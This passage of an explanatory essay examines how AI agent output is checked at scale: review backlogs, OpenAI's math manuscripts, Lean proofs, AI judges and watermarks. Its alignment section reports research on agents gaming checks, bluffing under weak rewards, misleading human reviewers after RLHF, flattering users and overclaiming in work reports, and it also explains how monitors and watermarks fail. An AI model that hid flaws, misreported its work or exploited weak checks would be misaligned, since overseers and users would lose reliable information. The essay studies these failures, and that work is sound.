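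Other studies tested more consequential behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues made 0.1% of the training text malicious. Three of the four behaviours they tried to plant were still measurable after the models had gone through further training as assistants. The exception was compliance with harmful requests. In *Nature Medicine* (2025), Alber and colleagues reported that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content in its medical answers by 4.8%. The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

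Like planted text, careless text about a made-up name may have no accurate pages to compete with. The made-up react-codeshift command spread to about as many repositories as there were documents in the poisoning experiment. The comparison is loose, because the experimenters designed their documents to produce an effect, and a model developer would probably remove many of the copied skill files as duplicates. Nobody has tested whether an accidental error that appears in that many repositories changes what a model recommends.

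## What it takes to check agent output at scale

An error that a reviewer removes before publication can't reach another system's answers or training data, but reviewers can check only a limited number of items. Suppose a team can check 100 items a day and agents send it 120. The backlog grows by 20 items a day. After 30 days it reaches 600, and a new item has to wait six days for a reviewer. To stop the backlog growing, the team can let one item in six through unchecked or spend a sixth less time on each check, but either choice will usually let more errors through.

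The team would have a backlog even if arrivals averaged slightly under 100 a day, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of items waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is arrivals divided by capacity. That gives 4 items at 80 arrivals a day, 19 at 95, and 99 at 99, so reviewers need spare time to keep the backlog small.

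### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

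The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each person had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average, and automated reviewers took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
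| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the percentages show only part of the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. On the same scale, reviews with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. People were therefore reviewing more code than before, but a smaller share of the total.

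After their first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so rework probably doesn't explain the delay. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. That comparison may include many changes that nobody read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

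The company's quality measures barely moved. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure covers unnoticed faults or code that works but will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may not do as well.

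Human-written code can get shorter checks too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests with no sign of AI, the figure was 46%.

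### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Some claims are much harder to check than others. Suppose an agent writes a guide to a backup program. A test can confirm in seconds that a command in the guide starts a backup. If the guide cites a benchmark in which the program beat a rival, a reviewer has to find the benchmark and read it. Only someone who knows the rules on medical records can judge whether the suggested settings suit a hospital. To confirm that the recommended disks last five years, a reviewer needs failure records from someone who has run such disks.

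Mathematics should be one of the easier subjects to check, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each published result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A mathematician who spent one week on each manuscript would need about 15 working years to read all 722.

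The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

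At the end of November, Infobae still listed only three withdrawals, or 0.4% of the manuscripts. The error rate is unknown because nobody has said how many manuscripts an expert has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof and wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

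Bad writing slows checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Another mathematician told *Scientific American* that the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before, so quality seems to vary.

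### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean is true, but the written proof beside it may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of their proof, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, so anyone who relied on the Lean result alone could have trusted the false argument.

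Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI had released in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. For one estimate, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version uses five, so Lean has confirmed a weaker statement than the one in the paper. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Bastounis's team also argues that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument concerns the hardest cases, and a person can still compare a particular proof with its translation.

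Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. A mathematician named Miller complained that one of them used an argument from his 2016 paper without crediting it, Scientific American reports. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the model had only found solutions that others had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A reviewer has to search the literature to catch such cases.

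OpenAI involved outside specialists earlier for three further results in late October. One result, if correct, refutes a 1999 hypothesis about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three experts will coordinate the checking, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis. Another result is about the physics of elementary particles, and OpenAI is withholding its 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it. This spares other researchers from studying a proof that may be wrong, but prevents them from finding any mistakes.

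### When the checker is also a model

If people can't keep up, a second model can check the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and their misses have a correlation r. The share that gets past both is:

missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Out of 1,000 errors, 120 would get through instead of 40. The second checker still helps, since one checker alone would miss 200.

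Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, chance would produce a match in a third of such cases. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Using a writer and a checker from different companies may therefore help less than it seems. However, the 60% is not a value for r, and errors on exam questions may be a poor guide to errors in code or web pages.

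Models used as judges can also overrate their own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models scored news summaries and rated their own higher than others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges also favoured other models whose mistakes resembled their own.

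AI checkers have also had successes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues built a fact-checker that splits an answer into single claims and searches Google for each. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the program correct in 76. The program cost less than a twentieth as much as the human annotators.

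The fact-checker treats its search results as correct, so it can reach a wrong verdict when pages have copied one another's errors. Both systems date from 2024, and newer models are probably better at the task.

A recent example from mathematics shows how much the instructions matter. GPT-6 Astra, the model that replaced the false factors in the Lean experiment, found the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes when Bastounis and colleagues told it that they suspected a particular lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper. Their prompt gave it a specific place to look and a specific question to answer. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the 722 manuscripts, and its response described the result as "a serious hallucination". Somebody who understands the subject has to check a verdict like that before it is of much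 use.

False alarms take up reviewers' time too. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag 160 false claims and 490 true ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong. Reviewers have 650 claims to look at instead of 10,000, but they may stop taking the warnings seriously.

### How people check AI work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy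 still fell from 82% to 46%.

Code reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code than with human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report further answers from what appears to be the same survey of 239 reviewers that they used to study how much effort review takes. Each reviewer answered matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

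| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is enough evidence to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause if nobody clearly took responsibility for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers describe what reviewers think they do, or would like to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's number of approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of reviews with comments stayed level. Both findings can be true, because a reviewer may sincerely want to reason through every critical case but have too many changes to approve in the time available.

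Experiments give mixed results on whether people check more carefully when they know AI wrote something. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the change as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complicated. In an experiment with 28 participants, Tang and colleagues found that people who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking. Smaller changes may therefore help reviewers at least as much as labels do, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

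### Random audits and review by risk

A team without time to check everything can examine a random sample. If it examines 300 of 10,000 generated pages and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the pages have one. (The usual shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size.) Random audits can also discourage carelessness. If each page has a 5% chance of being audited, a producer who publishes 50 bad pages has a 92% chance of having at least one examined (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

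The same method would work for the 722 manuscripts. Suppose experts chose 60 at random and found serious errors in three. The estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be more informative than a count of withdrawals, which depends on which papers people happened to read. The audit would leave any errors in the other 662 manuscripts uncorrected. An audit also works only if the auditors can recognise errors and the producer can't predict which items they will choose.

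Reviewers can also spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. The expected benefit of an hour of review is roughly:

(chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that review catches it) / hours needed

Suppose a change to payment code has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and a two-hour review would catch the error 60% of the time. That review saves an expected $150 per hour spent. A correction to a help page might have a 1% chance of causing a $50 loss. If a six-minute review catches 80% of such errors, it saves an expected $4 per hour, so reviewers should check the payment code first.

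It is hard to know how risky a change is before anyone has read it. The change to the backup program's "keep" setting would have looked routine, and a team that ranked changes by risk might have accepted it without review. A team can reduce this problem by auditing a random sample of the changes it considers safe. If the team finds serious errors in the sample, it knows its ranking is wrong. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read.

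### Debate and critique

Audits and risk rankings still require a reviewer who can recognise an error. Scalable oversight is research on helping people judge AI work that is too large or difficult for them to check unaided. One method is critique, in which a model, such as OpenAI's code critic, points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. Critique relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, which is usually true of a crash and less often true of a subtle gap in a long proof. It also can't help with flaws the critic misses.

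In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The honest debater doesn't have to explain everything, because it can show the judge the step where its opponent's argument fails.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether debates between language models help judges answer questions correctly. The debaters had read a story, and the judges had to answer a question about it without reading it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable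 evidence.

Debate helps less when the judge can already see all the evidence. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found that debate improved answers about texts the judge couldn't read. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the debaters had no extra information, debate gave mixed results compared with a judge answering alone.

Oversight is harder when the gap in ability between overseer and system is larger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave models ratings like those of chess players and estimated that overseers would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10.0% of the time when looking for a hidden flaw in code. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. The games are simplified, and the estimates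 depend on fitted curves.

A dishonest debater may also avoid exposure by making a very long argument. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found arguments in which the honest side knew that something was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. The honest side can then offer the judge only a suspicion against a detailed case. The mathematicians who gave up on some of OpenAI's manuscripts were in a similar position, although nobody had tried to mislead them.

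### Is checking becoming the scarce resource?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the cost of automating work is falling exponentially, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. As execution becomes cheap, they expect economic value to move to what stays scarce, such as reliable data to check against, cryptographic records of where something came from, and insurance against bad outcomes. The argument rests on a theoretical model, but the company where pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half fits its main prediction.

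Machines can speed up checking too. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, but people still had to compare the Lean code with the paper. Faster tools may leave human reviewers with fewer but harder questions, and it is unclear whether the total demand for their time will then rise or fall.

Companies can also hire and train more reviewers, but this takes longer than starting another agent, and newcomers may learn less if agents do the simple work that beginners used to practise on.

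Checking everything is also wasteful. A generated page that nobody reads can do little harm, and someone who asks for a dinner recipe can judge it by tasting the dish. The shortage of review matters most where a mistake has serious consequences and is hard to notice.

People may skip even quick checks if they have little to gain from them. A developer who publishes a setup guide without reading it saves ten minutes. If the guide contains a wrong command, a hundred people who follow it may lose an hour each, but the developer loses none of that time.

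## How agents learn to pass checks, and why that is an alignment problem

Companies train agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the checker sometimes accepts bad work, training makes that kind of bad work more likely too.

The checker may be a person, a program or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers. Because this is slow, developers usually train a second model to predict the choices and use its predictions as the score. For code, the score often comes from automated tests. For an essay or a research summary, it may come from an AI judge with a list of criteria. A wrong command in a setup guide doesn't lower the score if the rater doesn't run it, the tests don't cover it or the judge rates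 it as plausible.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimising for a metric can improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm. At first the metric and the goal improve together, since a model that learns to write working code passes more tests. Once hiding a fault becomes easier than fixing it, passing more tests no longer means the code is better.

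### A perfect pass rate with more flawed documents

Suppose agents write 1,000 documents, 100 of which have a serious flaw. A reviewer could see the flaw on the page in 80 of these, while the other 20 look fine. Reviewers catch the flaw in 72 of the 80 and reject those 72.

The agents then revise the 72 documents until they pass. They repair half and only hide the flaw in the other half, for example by replacing a command that obviously fails with a vague sentence about configuring the database.

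| | Before the revisions | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents accepted | 928 (92.8%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Flawed documents among those accepted | 28 (3.0%) | 64 (6.4%) |
| Flawed documents in total | 100 | 64 |

The agents fixed 36 flawed documents, but readers are still worse off, because the reviewers had been keeping all 72 rejected documents away from them. To stop the flawed share of accepted documents from rising, the agents would have had to repair at least 70 of the 72.

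A second round of review wouldn't help much. Only 8 of the 64 remaining flaws are visible, so reviewers who again catch nine in ten visible flaws would find about seven.

### When bluffing pays

The example assumes that agents hide half the flaws. In training, the proportion depends on what the checker rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a model that reads a short program and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. A checker can confirm that the program fails on that input, but tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. The researchers therefore gave a reward b for "correct" without checking it, and a reward r for "buggy" only if the program failed on the given input.

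On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An attempt to show the bug succeeds with probability p, so it earns p × r on average. The honest attempt therefore pays better when:

p × r / b > 1

One of the models gave a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so if a confirmed bug earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.735 points on average. Bluffing with an unchecked "correct" earns more than an honest attempt if the reward for that answer is 0.8 points, but less if it is 0.6.

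This rule predicted the results fairly well on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Training runs well below the threshold usually ended with a model that nearly always bluffed, and no run above it did. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model became better at proving its answers before bluffing took over. But rewarding "buggy" far more caused the opposite error, and at three times the threshold, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

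In one of the logic experiments, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still identify the true answer after the model had learned to bluff. Training had changed the model's answers without removing the information it needed to answer correctly. The models were small and the researchers deliberately rewarded unchecked answers, so the experiments show how bluffing can arise but not how often commercial training produces it.

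### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on human reviewers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The training reward for programs depended on only the two simplest tests, because reviewers tended to write a few simple tests themselves.

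| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the reviewers wrote. The programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

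When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, but the remedy requires a reliable way to tell which answers are correct. The study used small models that are now old, and its reviewers had no AI tools.

### Reward hacking in newer models

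Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well by exploiting a weakness in the check. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that did not undergo the same reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison between the two DeepSeek models suggestive, since it covers one family of models and one test.

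A model with a rate of zero on one benchmark may still look for shortcuts elsewhere. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models hard programming problems and made the existing solutions inaccessible. Nearly every model still tried to find one, for instance by searching the project's history. Gui believes models learn this habit from training tasks that leave the answer accessible.

A model may also behave honestly because it expects a check on its honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions from early and late in the training of models from OpenAI's o3 line. The researchers gave each version different beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These beliefs had a larger effect on the late version's willingness to lie than on the early version's.

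### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An agent with this tendency might write a public page confidently defending its user's mistake.

Human ratings can favour a less accurate model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions. When simulated users pushed for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Yet people who used these versions for discussions or writing feedback found the more accurate one less respectful and less satisfying. The versions told to flatter were rated no higher than the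 one without special instructions.

Preference ratings are probably not the main source of sycophancy, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example conversations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition that helps explain the mixed result. Preference training increases sycophancy only if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than other answers.

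### Reports of work that agents did not do

An agent's report on its own work may become a pull request description or a note that the next agent reads. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line of it. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it had skipped anything.

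Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A reader would therefore have trusted some of the least reliable reviews.

False reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent reported that its changes would create a database's missing tables, but the new code discarded every command meant to create them because each began with a comment.

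Errors in agents' reports on their work tend to make the work look better than it was. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. Random mistakes would presumably sometimes make the work look worse. Still, nine is a small number, and a report of failure contains fewer claims that could conflict with the records.

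Poor work can also have a simpler cause. Fortune (2026) describes an audit that called Claude Code "lazy", based on nearly 7,000 sessions. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 public pull requests and found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. People classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, and the most common fault was claiming changes that hadn't been made. The 1.7% isn't comparable with the 37%, because it comes from an automatic score that compares such things as the length of a description and the types of file it mentions. That score would usually miss a false claim that a change had fixed a crash.

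### Four sources of bad information

Readers often can't tell from the text alone whether a wrong sentence on a public page came from an honest error, training that rewarded work for looking correct, human misuse or an agent pursuing its own aims.

A model makes an honest error when it repeats a faulty source or fills a gap with a plausible guess. Published material contains many apparent examples, such as the made-up react-codeshift command. People make similar mistakes, and explaining them requires no hidden motive.

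Rewarding a model for how its work looks teaches it to produce work that looks finished or correct, whether or not it is. This could be why some pull request descriptions claim changes that the code doesn't contain, but those claims could also be ordinary mistakes. Wen's and Bottman's teams could identify the cause of the behaviour they studied because they changed the reward and saw the behaviour change. Testing a published page's cause in the same way would require access to the model developer's training process.

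In human misuse, a person wants the misleading text. The Pravda network's mass-produced articles appear to be examples, as do rankings in which companies put their own products first. The AI system may have done what its user asked, so making it follow users more closely would not help.

An agent with its own aims would publish false information to achieve something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. None of the studies of published pages and code discussed so far found this, though most weren't designed to look for it. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face shows that agents can take serious unauthorised action, but it did not involve publishing false information. Smyth and colleagues describe it as part of an attempt to game an evaluation, which fits a learned pursuit of high scores.

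*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that stop early, exaggerate their results and leave out problems, mostly on difficult tasks. It calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". The post attributes the pattern mainly to poor rewards in training and argues that coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage are unlikely causes. It relies largely on one researcher's unusually demanding use of two Claude models, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

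### Could small errors weaken human control?

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that machine learning could make people much better at achieving what they can measure, at the expense of goals that are harder to measure. He thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely to begin this way than with a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise. With documentation, a company can easily measure how many pages it has and how users rate them, but not whether its staff still understand the software.

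*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI systems replace people, the feedback that keeps institutions responsive to human interests may weaken, even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

Both arguments are about society as a whole. To reach the same conclusion from unreviewed information, five premises have to hold:

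1. **Agents learn to pass checks without meeting the goal behind them.** Experiments show that this can happen, and agents' false reports suggest that it happens in current products. The rates vary widely between models and tests, so developers can probably reduce it.

2. **The remaining flaws are harder to notice.** Wen's experiments support this for people with little time, and Redwood Research reports that misleading write-ups also fool AI reviewers. On the other hand, maintainers accepted only 28.3% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged, compared with 80.0% of the others, so some faults remain easy to spot.

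3. **People depend on the same texts to supervise AI systems.** Developers do use agents' reports to decide what to inspect. They can also run the code or read the logs, as researchers did to expose the false reports. FaithDetector, a program that Yang and colleagues built to compare coding agents' reports with their logs, scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The premise is strongest where nobody keeps logs or has time to use them.

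4. **Errors accumulate faster than anyone corrects them.** Reviewers are scarce, and AI checkers often make the same mistakes as AI writers. But human review of agents' code in public projects has increased, and the one small test of the web found no link between AI text and false claims. The overall trend is therefore unknown.

5. **People can't regain the ability to make corrections.** *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone doesn't imply either. A company can switch off an agent, although recovery would be difficult if the people who understood its software had left and only unreliable documents remained. This premise has the least evidence.

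*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such teams could win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. Similarly, a company that publishes documentation that nobody there has read might overtake one that reads everything it publishes, if customers don't notice the difference soon enough.

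*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause would give people time to improve their checks, but it would not correct the errors already in use.

### The case for calling it an ordinary quality problem

A sceptic can accept most of this evidence and still see no need to treat the problem as one of alignment. People have always relied on unchecked manuals, rumours and advice, and employees also learn to meet a target instead of doing the job well. Institutions survived by correcting the errors that mattered most. If newer models make fewer mistakes than the people who used to write the same pages, the average reader benefits, even if nobody reviews the pages.

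This objection is strong against the claim that unreviewed text by itself threatens human control, but weaker against the narrower claim that agents learn to satisfy a substitute for what developers want, which is misalignment by definition. Calling it a quality problem also doesn't settle how to fix it. Adding a check usually reduces ordinary errors, but if developers then train agents to pass that check, the remaining errors may become harder to find.

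The comparison with employees is also limited because a careless employee affects one workplace, while a habit learned in a single training run can appear wherever people use that model. This also makes correction easier in some ways, because a developer who fixes the model changes its later work everywhere. But its earlier work remains online, and later models may train on it.

Better average accuracy is a benefit, but a more accurate model can still mislead readers more often if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose 3% of an older model's pages contain a serious error, and readers notice four out of five of those errors. Then 0.6% of the pages mislead readers. If a newer model makes serious errors on 2% of its pages but readers notice only a quarter of them, 1.5% of its pages mislead readers.

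Little evidence shows which way this balance is moving. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 programming sessions and looked for problems that developers had complained about or corrected. Such problems became less common over time, but inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of them. These reports may still have become less common overall, and the study could not count any that developers failed to notice.

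The April 2026 Redwood Research post gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour it describes will become much rarer within a year on comparable tasks, but says similar behaviour will probably persist on tasks that even experts find very hard to check.

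## Labels, provenance and rules

Readers need separate evidence of who wrote a text, where its information came from and whether anyone checked it. For the setup guide with the wrong installation command, a label could show that an AI system wrote the guide, but not where the command came from or whether anyone had run it. A link to the package's official page would identify the source, and a note from a developer who had followed the guide on a clean computer would show that someone had checked it.

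| Remedy | Was AI involved? | Where did the claim come from? | Did anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or AI label | Yes, if it is intact and genuine | No | No |
| Signed provenance record | Only if the signer recorded it | Shows who signed the file, not where its facts came from | Only if a reviewer signed |
| Link to an exact source | No | Yes | No |
| Record of review | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer was honest |

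### How a watermark changes word choice

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to be chosen. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to leave a hidden statistical trace in these choices. At each step, the system uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. When several tokens would fit, the model picks a green one more often than chance, but it still writes the only fitting token even if it is red.

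Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a human text of T tokens should have about γT green ones. For a text with G green tokens, the detection statistic is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage has 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100. Then z is 30/√50, or 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 human passages would score that high. A 40-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens has 26, which gives a z of only 1.9. About one in 25 human passages of that length would score that high, so a detector can't safely flag it.

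An editor who replaces 30% of the tokens at random removes about half of the trace. A surviving token is still useful to the detector only if the token before it also survived, because the earlier token determined the lists. Both survive in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7). In the 200-token example, the surplus of 30 green tokens falls to about 15, and z falls to 2.1. Translation replaces every token, so it usually removes the trace completely.

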